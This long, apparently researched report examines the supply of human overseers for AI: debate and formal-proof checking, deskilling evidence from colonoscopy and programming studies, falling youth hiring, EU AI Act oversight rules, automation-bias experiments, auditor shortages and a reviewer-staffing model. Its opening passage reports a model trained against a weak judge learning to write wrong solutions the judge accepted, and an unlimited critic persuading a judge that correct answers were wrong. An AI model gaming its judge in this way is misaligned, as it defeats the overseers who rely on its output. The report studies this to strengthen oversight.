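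In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems, using the verdicts of a weaker judge model as the reward. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. With a critic arguing against each solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The best accuracy in training was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without, compared with 77.3% when a program checked the final answers.

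The critic had to be limited to 150 words. In early trials without a limit, it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, so it must have persuaded the judge that many correct solutions were wrong. In those trials, correct solutions were easier to attack than to defend. No people acted as judges in this work, but people might also accept long objections because they tire of reading them.

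### Letting a computer check the proof

Formal verification with a program such as Lean avoids persuasion altogether. The program checks each step of a proof mechanically, so the result does not depend on how clever or honest the person or system that wrote it is. The human reviewer only has to judge whether the formal statement being proved matches the intended claim, though that can be difficult.

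Suppose a programmer wants proof that a sorting program works, and states the requirement as "the output is in ascending order". A program that always returns an empty list meets that requirement, and the proof checker Lean would accept a proof that it does. The programmer should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input. Spotting that omission takes someone who understands what the program is for.

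How much expertise a reviewer needs depends on the statement being proved. A schoolchild can understand the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem, that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Anthropic reports that a team of Claude agents wrote a complete Lean proof of it in just under two weeks. A separate program confirmed that their theorem matched the statement in Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics. Hardly anyone could have reviewed the proof line by line, but many people can judge whether it proves the right theorem.

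Many conjectures in research mathematics, by contrast, depend on specialised definitions. Only someone trained in the relevant branch can tell whether the formal definitions in Lean express the conjecture.

Proofs about software can take a lot of work. Experts needed about 20 person-years to verify seL4, the core of an operating system. If AI takes over this work, people will still have to decide what to prove. For example, a proof might show that a program cannot crash with a memory error as long as its input stays below a set size. An engineer would still have to judge whether customers' inputs will stay below that size, and whether memory errors are the main danger.

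AI can also help write the requirements. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Agentic Proving for Program Verification*, found that Claude wrote arguably valid specifications for 98.8% of the problems in a standard test, of which 81.3% also passed the test's automatic check. For about one problem in six, a reader could defend the specification but the automatic check did not accept it. An organisation would want a person who knows what the software should do to judge these cases.

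### Which demands fall and which appear

Debate and AI assistance most clearly reduce the expertise needed to check an individual item. A lay rater with good quotations can settle many factual questions, and a reviewer using the proof checker Lean does not have to follow the proof. Fewer reviewers can also be needed if the AI's confidence shows which items require a person. But most of these results come from questions with known answers, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports no documented case of a leading developer using such oversight methods in production.

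Setting up the system takes more expertise than using it. Google DeepMind's researchers could choose the 62% threshold only because better raters had already established the right answers. They would have to repeat some of that work whenever the AI or the raters changed, because the help stopped raising accuracy as raters improved. People also have to sample the answers that the AI is confident about and write the requirements that a formal proof must satisfy. These jobs require knowledge of the subject and of statistics or formal logic, and familiarity with how the AI tends to fail.

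Raters need a different skill, the ability to disagree with a fluent explanation when it is wrong. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's safety plan, warns that raters who are "spoon-fed" a persuasive answer might always defer to the AI. Numeracy and reasoning tests barely predicted who would judge well with a chatbot's help, so employers have no proven test for this skill. They can measure it directly by giving raters some items where they know the AI is wrong, but experts are again needed to prepare them.

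The need for such people may grow. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

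## Doctors and programmers who work with AI: where future supervisors get their practice

Even methods that let less expert people judge AI need some experts to set them up and check the results. Those experts mostly learned their subject by doing the work, and AI now does a growing part of it. A learner who hands a task to a machine loses chances for "repetition, correction, and consolidation", as *Ontological deskilling*, a paper on medical expertise, puts it. In a hypothetical example from the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, a lawyer reviews AI-drafted contracts for two years instead of writing them and may stop noticing when a clause is missing. Bainbridge raised the same worry about process plants in 1983.

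Deskilling can mean that experts lose a skill or that learners never acquire it. Employers can also cut off the supply of future experts by no longer hiring learners. An organisation might have one of these problems without the others, and the evidence for each is quite different.

### Polish endoscopists before and after AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software marks suspicious spots on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

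Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software in late 2021. The software then switched on or off automatically by date, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. The researchers compared only examinations done without AI, in roughly the three months before the change and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4% (145 of 648), and the 95% confidence interval for the drop was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Adjusting for patients' age and sex did not remove the effect.

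Other things also changed, which weakens this evidence. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to see more people from their waiting lists. Total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or busier doctors may have hurried. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the study has no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel as they withdrew the camera. Even with the software on, the detection rate was 25.3%, lower than before AI was introduced. This fits a change in patients at least as well as a loss of skill.

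Lack of practice is an unlikely explanation for the decline. The doctors did 648 examinations without AI in the second period, not many fewer than the 795 in the first, and three months is a short time to forget a skill learned over decades. If the decline was real, the doctors had probably become less attentive. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less when they used detection software.

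### No lasting loss in Norway

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
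|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 previous colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more growths while the software was on. Adjusted for differences between patients, their detection rate was about the same in the last phase as in the first, so they had neither gained nor lost skill. This result is less certain because three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval rules out a lasting decline as large as the one in the Polish study, although the two studies counted different kinds of growth.

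Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be temporary, since the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days during the period when the researchers measured their unaided work. The experienced Norwegians may never have relied on the software, which made no clear difference to their results. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, describes a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues that also found no decline in unaided detection, and found some improvement among doctors who were already good at it. That study covered a single centre, and its team included developers of the software.

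*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. So the case that experts lose their skills is weak so far, at least over months. A temporary loss of attention would still matter for oversight, because supervisors work while the AI is running.

### Programmers learning a new library

There is better evidence that AI can stop people from learning. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised experiment connected with Anthropic. The 52 programmers who took part had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using Trio, a library of ready-made Python code that none of them had used before. Half had access to an AI assistant that could write the whole answer. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on the concepts they had just used.

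The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the group without it. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, the skill a reviewer of AI-written code needs most. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned this skill by making more mistakes and fixing them. The AI users finished about two minutes sooner on average, which could be chance. However, all of them completed both tasks, while four people without AI did not.

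The researchers watched screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked:

| Way of using AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
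| Began with questions, then handed the work over | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had AI fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The 12 people who asked for explanations or concepts averaged about 69%, slightly more than those without AI. The other 12 averaged about 33%. Asking only about concepts took just two and a half minutes longer than having AI write everything. The participants chose their own approach, though, and people who ask good questions may learn more anyway, so the experiment does not show that telling everyone to ask for explanations would close the gap.

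The quiz came straight after the task, so it does not show what people would remember a month later. Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but 29 of the 52 had been coding for at least seven years. They were learning a new tool, and somebody learning to program from scratch might lose more or less. The assistant was GPT-4o, now an old chat model. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with AI agents, because users don't have to think through as many questions.

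Other research has mostly found the same. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that controlled experiments repeatedly find that people perform better with AI but that their ability without it is unchanged or lower, depending heavily on how they use the AI. It does not conclude that AI is eroding learning at scale, because workplace records show what people produce with AI but not what they could do alone.

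### Fewer young workers in exposed jobs

Learners also need a job to learn in. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from ADP, a US payroll company, to compare occupations by how much of their work AI could do. They found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, including software development and customer service, had fallen 16% relative to other jobs, after allowing for changes at individual firms.

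Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) extended the data to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month, and switched to a simpler measure. Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of young workers fell 11% in the more exposed occupations and rose 10% in the less exposed ones. Young employment in the more exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment in the less exposed ones (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier, the shortfall on the same measure was 15%. Older workers showed no comparable gap. The shortfall came mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, and they did not dismiss more of them.

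Interest rates rose in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, and technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic. Either could have reduced hiring without any help from AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several such explanations by comparing the most and least exposed fifths of occupations:

| Adjusted for | Gap in growth, ages 22 to 25 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 points |
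| Remote work | 15 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9 points |
| All three | 8 points, not statistically significant |

Interest rates seem to explain very little of the gap, although the measure of sensitivity to rates comes from data before 2020 and may suit factories and construction better than office work. Overhiring in technology isn't enough to explain it either, because the gap hardly changes when computer occupations are left out. Young people's employment in exposed jobs rose sharply relative to other jobs during the pandemic, but that gain had disappeared by November 2022, and the decline continued for more than three years.

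Education is harder to dismiss, since adjusting for it halves the gap. Perhaps the job market for graduates worsened for other reasons, such as disrupted schooling. Or perhaps AI is best at what people learn from textbooks, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's own effect. The payroll sample also overrepresents larger firms. In a national survey covering 2022 to 2024, the gap was about 2 points and could have been zero, compared with 13 points in the payroll data. Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the decline.

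An 11% fall leaves most of the entry-level workforce in place. But if the decline continues, employers will later have fewer experienced people to choose supervisors from, whatever reduced the hiring.

### When a gap would appear

Research cited by Pedersen and colleagues found that doctors needed 325 colonoscopies to detect adenomas adequately in male patients and 539 in female patients. Bernhofer, Prosenz and colleagues counted doctors as experts only after more than 2,000 colonoscopies in *The impact of artificial intelligence on the adenoma detection rate* (2025). A trainee who did 200 a year would reach 539 in just under three years and 2,000 in ten. A hospital that began training doctors badly in 2026 might therefore not run short of experts until the mid-2030s.

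Programming has no such count. Senior reviewers usually need more than the two and a half years of full-time practice that Hawley's team cited for complex skills. If seven years is a reasonable minimum, a company that hired fewer beginners in 2023 would first notice a shortage of senior reviewers in 2030. Until then, its experienced staff could make the arrangement look sustainable, as the first supervisors did in the automated plants Bainbridge described.

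### Ways to preserve practice

The World Economic Forum article recommends regular work without AI, as pilots regularly fly without the autopilot, but offers no evidence that this works for office jobs. Research on naval pilots linked fewer training hours to worse landings, which suggests that experts benefit from continued practice. But the Polish doctors' detection rate fell even though they still did almost half of their examinations without AI after the software arrived. People may also need feedback on their unaided work to find out what they missed.

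Employers would also have to enforce a ban on AI during practice. In an early trial of a programming experiment, 35% of the people told not to use AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did after clearer warnings. Making AI a little less convenient might help. In a logic-puzzle experiment reported in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants used AI more when it was cheaper. Those who asked for it did worse once it was gone, though some of them may have been weaker at puzzles to begin with.

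Simulators can supply cases that rarely come up at work, although Hawley found it hard to rehearse the extreme situations that matter most on Patriot. Programming should be easier to simulate. A company can restore an old version of its software with a known fault and ask a learner to find the fault, without risk to customers.

AI can also teach. The strongest result still comes from the Digital Tutor, the Navy's 16-week course for information technicians. In medicine, Mori, Kopylov and colleagues cite an AI-based training system that significantly improved students' diagnoses in stomach examinations, in *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*. Both systems were built to teach, whereas the Norwegian learners used software built to find polyps, which raised their results only while it was on. Anthropic points to the learning modes in commercial chatbots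 as a possible remedy for programmers, but its experiment did not test them.

Mori and colleagues wrote their curriculum for the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy, which wants doctors to have basic competence before they use AI and hospitals to monitor detection rates before, during and after they introduce it. The curriculum doesn't recommend when trainees should start using AI, because there is too little evidence.

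Tests without AI can at least identify who has learned. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers on a practice website from 2018 to 2025. Practice patterns associated with AI use were correlated with slower improvement among most users, but not among those who had qualified for elite contests that prohibit AI. This is probably because the people who qualify tend to use AI to practise more rather than to avoid practice. An employer could use a similar test to choose reviewers, but the test would not increase the number of qualified people.

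None of these remedies helps a graduate who cannot get a first job. An employer that hires beginners pays for their training and may then lose them to a competitor, as the Air Force lost sensor operators to contractors. Each company therefore has a reason to let others do the training, even if they will all need experienced reviewers in ten years.

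## Laws and agreements that call for qualified overseers

If each company leaves the training of reviewers to its competitors, governments could require all of them to employ qualified people. The European Union has gone furthest with the AI Act, which will create many posts for overseers. The Act contains no exam or licence for them, and each employer has to find or train its own. In the United States, a voluntary agreement and a state law are creating a separate demand for outside auditors of AI companies.

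### What an overseer must be able to do

The AI Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops a high-risk system, and the deployer, which uses it. Article 14 is mostly about the provider. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must supply the system in a form that enables the overseer to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, monitor it and notice when something goes wrong;
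- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override its output;
- stop it safely.

The provider can build a stop button, but the other abilities also depend on the person. A hospital could buy a scan-reading tool with an excellent display and still have nobody on the night shift who can tell when the tool misses a bleed.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to assign oversight to people with competence, training, authority and "the necessary support". It leaves deployers free to organise their own resources, and it sets no minimum experience and no limit on how many cases one person may oversee. Deployers must also suspend a system if they have reason to think it presents a risk, so the duty depends on someone noticing the risk.

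An employer cannot avoid these duties by having a person approve every decision. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) quotes the Commission's view that human involvement "has no effect on the classification" of a system as high-risk.

For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a list, Article 14 bars the deployer from acting on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately confirmed it. If each wrongly confirmed 10% of false matches, and their mistakes were independent, only 1% would get past both. In practice both look at the same pictures, so a close lookalike may well fool them both. This requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, although a false match in these areas can do a great deal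 of harm.

### Later deadlines and a weaker rule on AI literacy

The 2026 amendments took effect on 27 July. The dates below come from the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Article 4, on AI literacy | 2 February 2025 (weakened in July 2026) |
| Articles 14 and 26, for stand-alone systems such as those that rank job applicants | 2 December 2027 |
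| Articles 14 and 26, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk systems intended for public authorities, including older ones | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

A private company that keeps using an older high-risk system is covered only if the system's design changes significantly after the relevant date. Demand for overseers will therefore probably grow over several years as companies replace their software. Employers could use that time to train people.

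Article 4 applies to everyone who works with AI, whether or not the system is high-risk. It used to require providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. They now have to "take measures to support the development" of it, and need not guarantee any particular level in any individual. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) justifies the change on the grounds that a strict duty did not suit every kind of organisation and burdened smaller ones in particular. The competence rule for overseers of high-risk systems still stands, but an employer could now comply with Article 4 even if an office worker who checks an ordinary chatbot's output has taken only an optional online course.

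### What counts as competence, and who checks it?

The Act does not define competence. The amendments instruct the Commission to write guidelines on Article 26, which may help. A European standard on human oversight is also in preparation, and DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) lists a draft that was open for public comment until 7 October 2026. DIN says the standard is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, so it may be less useful to a hospital deciding whom to appoint.

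Compliance is also hard to check. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that traditional compliance tests do not easily cover a requirement for effective oversight. An inspector can test a stop button by pressing it, but would have to watch how an overseer responds to wrong output to find out whether that person remains aware of automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* adds that this awareness requirement falls on providers, although system design and conditions of use also cause the bias. Deployers control many of those conditions, including how many cases an overseer must handle per hour.

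Some companies have done little so far. According to the IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, teams that need to document competent oversight tend to point to an organisational chart. A chart shows who holds the post, and possibly that they have the authority to intervene, but not that they would recognise an error.

Researchers have not settled who is qualified to oversee AI either, and Gaube and colleagues list this among the fundamental open questions. The question is hard partly because "oversight" covers tasks of very different difficulty. In their account, the least demanding is taking over when the system fails or reaches its limits. Detecting its errors is harder. The hardest is relying on the system just enough that the person and the machine together do better than either would alone, which did not happen in most experiments on AI assistance.

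*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) uses a list of four conditions for an effective overseer. The person needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own actions (not being exhausted or drunk, for example), and the motivation to do the job properly. Article 26 clearly covers the first two with its references to authority and competence. The other two can change from one shift to the next, as the Air Force's drone crews showed, so a year-old certificate is poor evidence of them.

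Faas and colleagues also ran workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists oversaw an AI that graded student tests. Participants had 20 minutes to check the grades for two exercises, with 41 answers each. Many tried to check everything, which would have left them less than 15 seconds per answer, and they found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to work out where the AI tended to go wrong, or to concentrate on borderline grades. They already knew the subject, so a stricter entry requirement would not have helped them much, but they needed more time or a better way of choosing what to check. The workshops were small and explored how people experienced the task. They did not measure how many errors each approach would have caught.

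### Why a little knowledge of AI may be a problem

A large experiment gives some reason to worry about short courses, an obvious way for employers to document an overseer's training. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds they then received advice, described as coming from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

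The researchers scored participants on their familiarity with AI (such as having read about it in the news), their knowledge (two quiz questions) and their experience (such as programming). They then estimated how likely people were to change their answer after the AI advised them.

| Measure | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
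| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

People with a little background in AI were the most easily swayed. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners learn enough to feel confident without recognizing what they don't know.

The fall at the upper end is less certain than the table suggests. If B is the combined score, from 0 to 1, the fitted equation is

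log-odds of changing the answer = constant + 1.289B − 1.547B²

The 16% is the equation's result for a perfect score of 1, which nobody achieved. For the highest score in the sample, 0.86, the equation gives about 19%, hardly different from the 20% for the lowest score. Only 25 people answered both quiz questions correctly, so the experiment contains very little information about real experts.

The position of the peak matters for training. Calculated from the equation, it is at a score of about 0.42 (1.289 ÷ (2 × 1.547)), and about three-quarters of participants scored below 0.31. If that is right, a modest amount of extra knowledge would make most people more reliant on AI. But in the raw averages the peak is near the typical score of about 0.2, so roughly half the participants would already have been past it.

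Changing an answer doesn't always show automation bias, because the AI was sometimes right. The results for participants who had done poorly in practice are better evidence. When they changed their answers, those with little background in AI were right about 50% of the time, and those with a lot were right nearly 70% of the time. People who were good at the task were harder to sway. Those who got every practice round right changed their answer after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right. Training in the subject may therefore protect an overseer about as well as training in AI.

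The results suggest that employers should test overseers with some wrong AI output after a course, because people who have attended one may be more confident without having better judgement. The results do not show that a short course would make anyone worse, since nobody took a course in this experiment and people who already know a lot about AI may differ from others in many ways.

### What West Point cadets did differently

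A later experiment tested people with much more training. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, where all students learn about AI and military decision-making. They compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier sample. In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the public. In rounds where the AI was wrong, the estimates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores.

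Cadets also paid more attention to how well tested the adviser was. They changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when told that it had been tested extensively and in 4.6% when told that testing was still under way. The public hardly distinguished between the two. The cadets' attention to testing is close to what Article 14 means by understanding a system's capacities and limitations.

The experiment does not prove that training made the difference. West Point selects its students, the cadets earned course credit for taking part, and they did the task in 2025, three years after the public. Once the researchers controlled for group, background in AI did not predict who would follow wrong advice, so general knowledge of AI was apparently not what protected the cadets.

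Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice about equally often, in roughly 45% of rounds. That figure is hard to interpret because the 516 rounds they counted for cadets are nearly all of the roughly 524 easier rounds with AI advice (236 × 5 × 4/9), so they seem to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. Someone who was right from the start and kept their answer would then count as having rejected correct advice.

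Few employers could offer an education like West Point's. Michael Horowitz, who worked on both experiments, told Defense One that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now" (*West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds*, 2026).

### Who will audit the AI companies?

AI developers' need for outside evaluators, in addition to their own overseers, is growing quickly. Six US companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are not due until a month later, so the companies must choose auditors before they know exactly what the auditors will check. Illinois will require large developers of frontier models to have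 an independent audit every year from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). A draft federal bill, the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

Few people seem to do this work already. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes giving employee-like access to six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) lists agreements with four embedded assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, Transluce and METR again. If all six companies wanted a team as large as METR's at Anthropic, they would need 36 people. That is few compared with the engineers they employ, but each evaluator has to understand frontier models well enough to notice what the developer missed, and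 the developers want to hire the same people. Some audit work may be easier to staff, because an accountant or security auditor could check whether a company follows its own procedures without being able to judge whether a model is dangerous.

Regulators also need specialists. The 2026 amendments gave the EU's AI Office, part of the Commission, sole responsibility for supervising many systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, and AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. The Office may impose fines, inspect offices and order companies to explain their systems. When a national authority refers a case, the Office has four months to say whether it will act. It is to receive "adequate resources", subject to the normal budget procedure, but the amendments set no staff number.

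To ease a staff shortage, the Office may appoint independent experts and auditors, or borrow staff from national authorities with their agreement. It can also recover enforcement costs, including staff costs, from companies that break the rules. Approved testing organisations will carry out the assessments that some systems need before they go on sale. These powers help more with funding than with finding qualified people, since outside experts may already work for AI companies or for another public body, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models but does not regulate them.

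### Could the profession grow to meet the demand?

Financial auditing is an encouraging precedent for AI audits. In 1933 the US Congress required companies that sold securities to the public to provide accounts certified by an independent accountant. This gave accountants steady work and firms a reason to train more of them. A legal requirement for AI audits could do the same, because students and employers are more likely to invest in a skill that companies will have to pay for every year. On this view, it would be a mistake to delay the requirement until there are enough qualified auditors, because few people would train for a job that did not yet exist.

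But accountants had a head start. New York had licensed public accountants since 1896, so by 1933 the profession had exams and experienced members who could teach newcomers. AI evaluation has no comparable licence. There is also little time to train people. Illinois's governor signed the audit law in July 2026, about a year and a half before 2028 begins, and Hawley's team cited an estimate that a complex skill takes two and a half years of full-time practice. The first auditors will therefore have to come mainly from related fields, such as security testing and machine-learning engineering. If many of them leave jobs reviewing AI systems for their own employers, the new rules will at first shift the shortage from auditing to internal review.

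## A worked calculation for staffing a team that reviews AI agents

An employer can estimate whether it will have enough reviewers by comparing the number it needs with the number it can recruit and train. Suppose an insurance company uses AI agents to handle claims. The figures in this example are invented.

### How many reviewers the work requires

reviewers needed = actions per day × share sent to a person × minutes per review ÷ productive minutes per reviewer per day

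| Input (all invented) | Value |
|---|---|
| Actions by the agents per day | 30,000 |
| Share sent to a person | 10% |
| Minutes per review | 10 |
| Productive minutes per reviewer per day, after breaks, meetings and absences | 300 |

The agents send 3,000 actions a day to people. These take 30,000 minutes to review, so the company needs 100 reviewers.

Real values vary widely between tasks. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI systems on 750 audits of patient records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury after a scan. Two of the systems, working alone, were 72.8% and 72.5% accurate. Reaching 76% required people to review 39.2% of the first system's cases but only 29.6% of the second's, presumably because the second system's stated confidence was a better guide to its mistakes. At those rates, the insurer would need 392 reviewers for the first system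 or 296 for the second.

The time each review takes can matter even more. *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of AI on professional work, estimated that an expert needed 109 minutes on average to assess one piece of a model's work, at a cost of about $86. At that pace, the insurer would need 1,090 reviewers.

Reviewers also can't stay attentive all day. The EU lets airport screeners inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time, although researchers know little about how performance changes over longer periods, according to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*. If the insurer allowed 20 minutes of reviewing in each hour of an eight-hour day (an invented rule), each reviewer would have 160 productive minutes and the company would need 188 people.

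### How many people can do the work

reviewers available = entrants per year × share above the ability threshold × pass rate × average years in post

| Input (all invented) | Value |
|---|---|
| Entrants per year | 300 |
| Ability threshold | one standard deviation above average |
| Pass rate on the training course | 70% |
| Average time in post | 3 years |

The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around the average. If ability follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, 15.9% of people lie more than one standard deviation above average. About 48 of the 300 entrants would then qualify for the course, and 33 would pass it. If each stays three years, the team settles at about 100. The inputs were chosen so that this figure would match the demand.

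The pool shrinks faster and faster as the threshold rises:

| Requirement | Share of entrants who meet it | Reviewers available |
|---|---|---|
| One ability, 1 standard deviation above average | 15.9% | 100 |
| One ability, 2 standard deviations | 2.3% | 14 |
| One ability, 3 standard deviations | 0.13% | fewer than 1 |
| Two unrelated abilities, 1 standard deviation each | 2.5% | 16 |
| Two abilities with a correlation of 0.5, 1 standard deviation each | 6.3% | 39 |

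Going from one standard deviation to two cuts the pool by a factor of 7, and going from two to three cuts it by a factor of 17.

The last two rows add a second requirement, such as staying alert through long runs of correct output. If the two abilities are unrelated, only 15.9% of the 15.9% who meet the first requirement also meet the second, or about 2.5% overall. If people who are good at one tend to be good at the other, the second requirement excludes fewer of them, and with a perfect correlation it excludes nobody. An employer who does not know the correlation therefore cannot tell whether a second test will remove a few people from the team or most of them.

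### Changing one input at a time

| Change (all invented) | Needed | Available |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| Threshold half a standard deviation higher | 100 | 42 |
| Threshold half a standard deviation lower | 100 | 194 |
| Course of 12 months instead of 6 | 100 | 83 |
| Half the reviewers leave each year instead of a third | 100 | 67 |
| 20% of actions reviewed instead of 10% | 200 | 100 |
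| AI help cuts a review from 10 minutes to 7 | 70 | 100 |

The row on course length assumes that people leave three and a half years after starting the course, so a longer course leaves them less time in the job. If the company also had a fixed number of instructors, as was the problem with the longer Reaper course, it could train only half as many people, and the team would fall to about 42.

The threshold matters most in this example. Halving any other supply-side input halves the number of reviewers, but raising the threshold has a larger effect the higher it already is. Raising it by half a standard deviation cuts the pool by a factor of 2.4 when it starts at one standard deviation, and by 3.7 when it starts at two. AI help that lets slightly less able people do the job may therefore be worth more than help that saves three minutes. But this ranking depends on the sizes of the changes,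 which are invented. Because the share reviewed and the minutes per review vary so much between real tasks, a company that has not measured them should probably do that first.

AI help can also add work. After open-source software projects adopted an AI reviewer, their maintainers reviewed about 10% more proposed changes and 14% more comments on each, according to *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026). Contributors initially became more active, and bots submitted more and more changes. The insurer would need 125 reviewers if its workload grew in the same way and review time rose in proportion to comments.

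A more accurate agent saves less checking than one might expect. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models checking as a search in which the chance of finding an error within V minutes is

1 − e^(−V ÷ κ)

where κ is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. Lijo's illustration sets κ at 5 minutes and assumes that an error takes 10 minutes to repair when the reviewer finds it and 600 minutes to deal with later. It is then worth spending about 12.3 minutes on each item if the agent is wrong 10% of the time, and 8.9 minutes if it is wrong 5% of the time. Halving the error rate saves only about a quarter of the time. The work also becomes no more accurate, because the reviewer checks less as the agent improves and lets through errors in about 0.85% of items either way.

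Once the agent's error rate is below 0.85%, checking is no longer worth the time. But to be 95% confident that the rate is that low, the company would have to check 352 items and find no errors.

The same formula can estimate the effect of a shortage. If the insurer has 42 reviewers for work that needs 100, each review gets 4.2 minutes instead of 10, and the chance of finding an error falls from 86% to 57%. Something similar may be happening in software. In the public AI code examined in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell for all types of changes, including those with no trace of AI. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the queue for substantive review never returned to its earlier speed.

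### Why attention costs more when errors are rare

So far, the calculation takes for granted that reviewers spend their minutes actually reviewing. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School have modelled why they might not. In what they call the human-AI contracting paradox, the pay needed to keep people checking consistently rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable, according to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a more general version that includes Bastani and Cachon's result as a special case. It rests on these assumptions:

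- The AI makes an error with probability p, and the reviewer knows p.
- Checking takes effort, which the employer cannot observe.
- More effort catches more errors, with diminishing returns.
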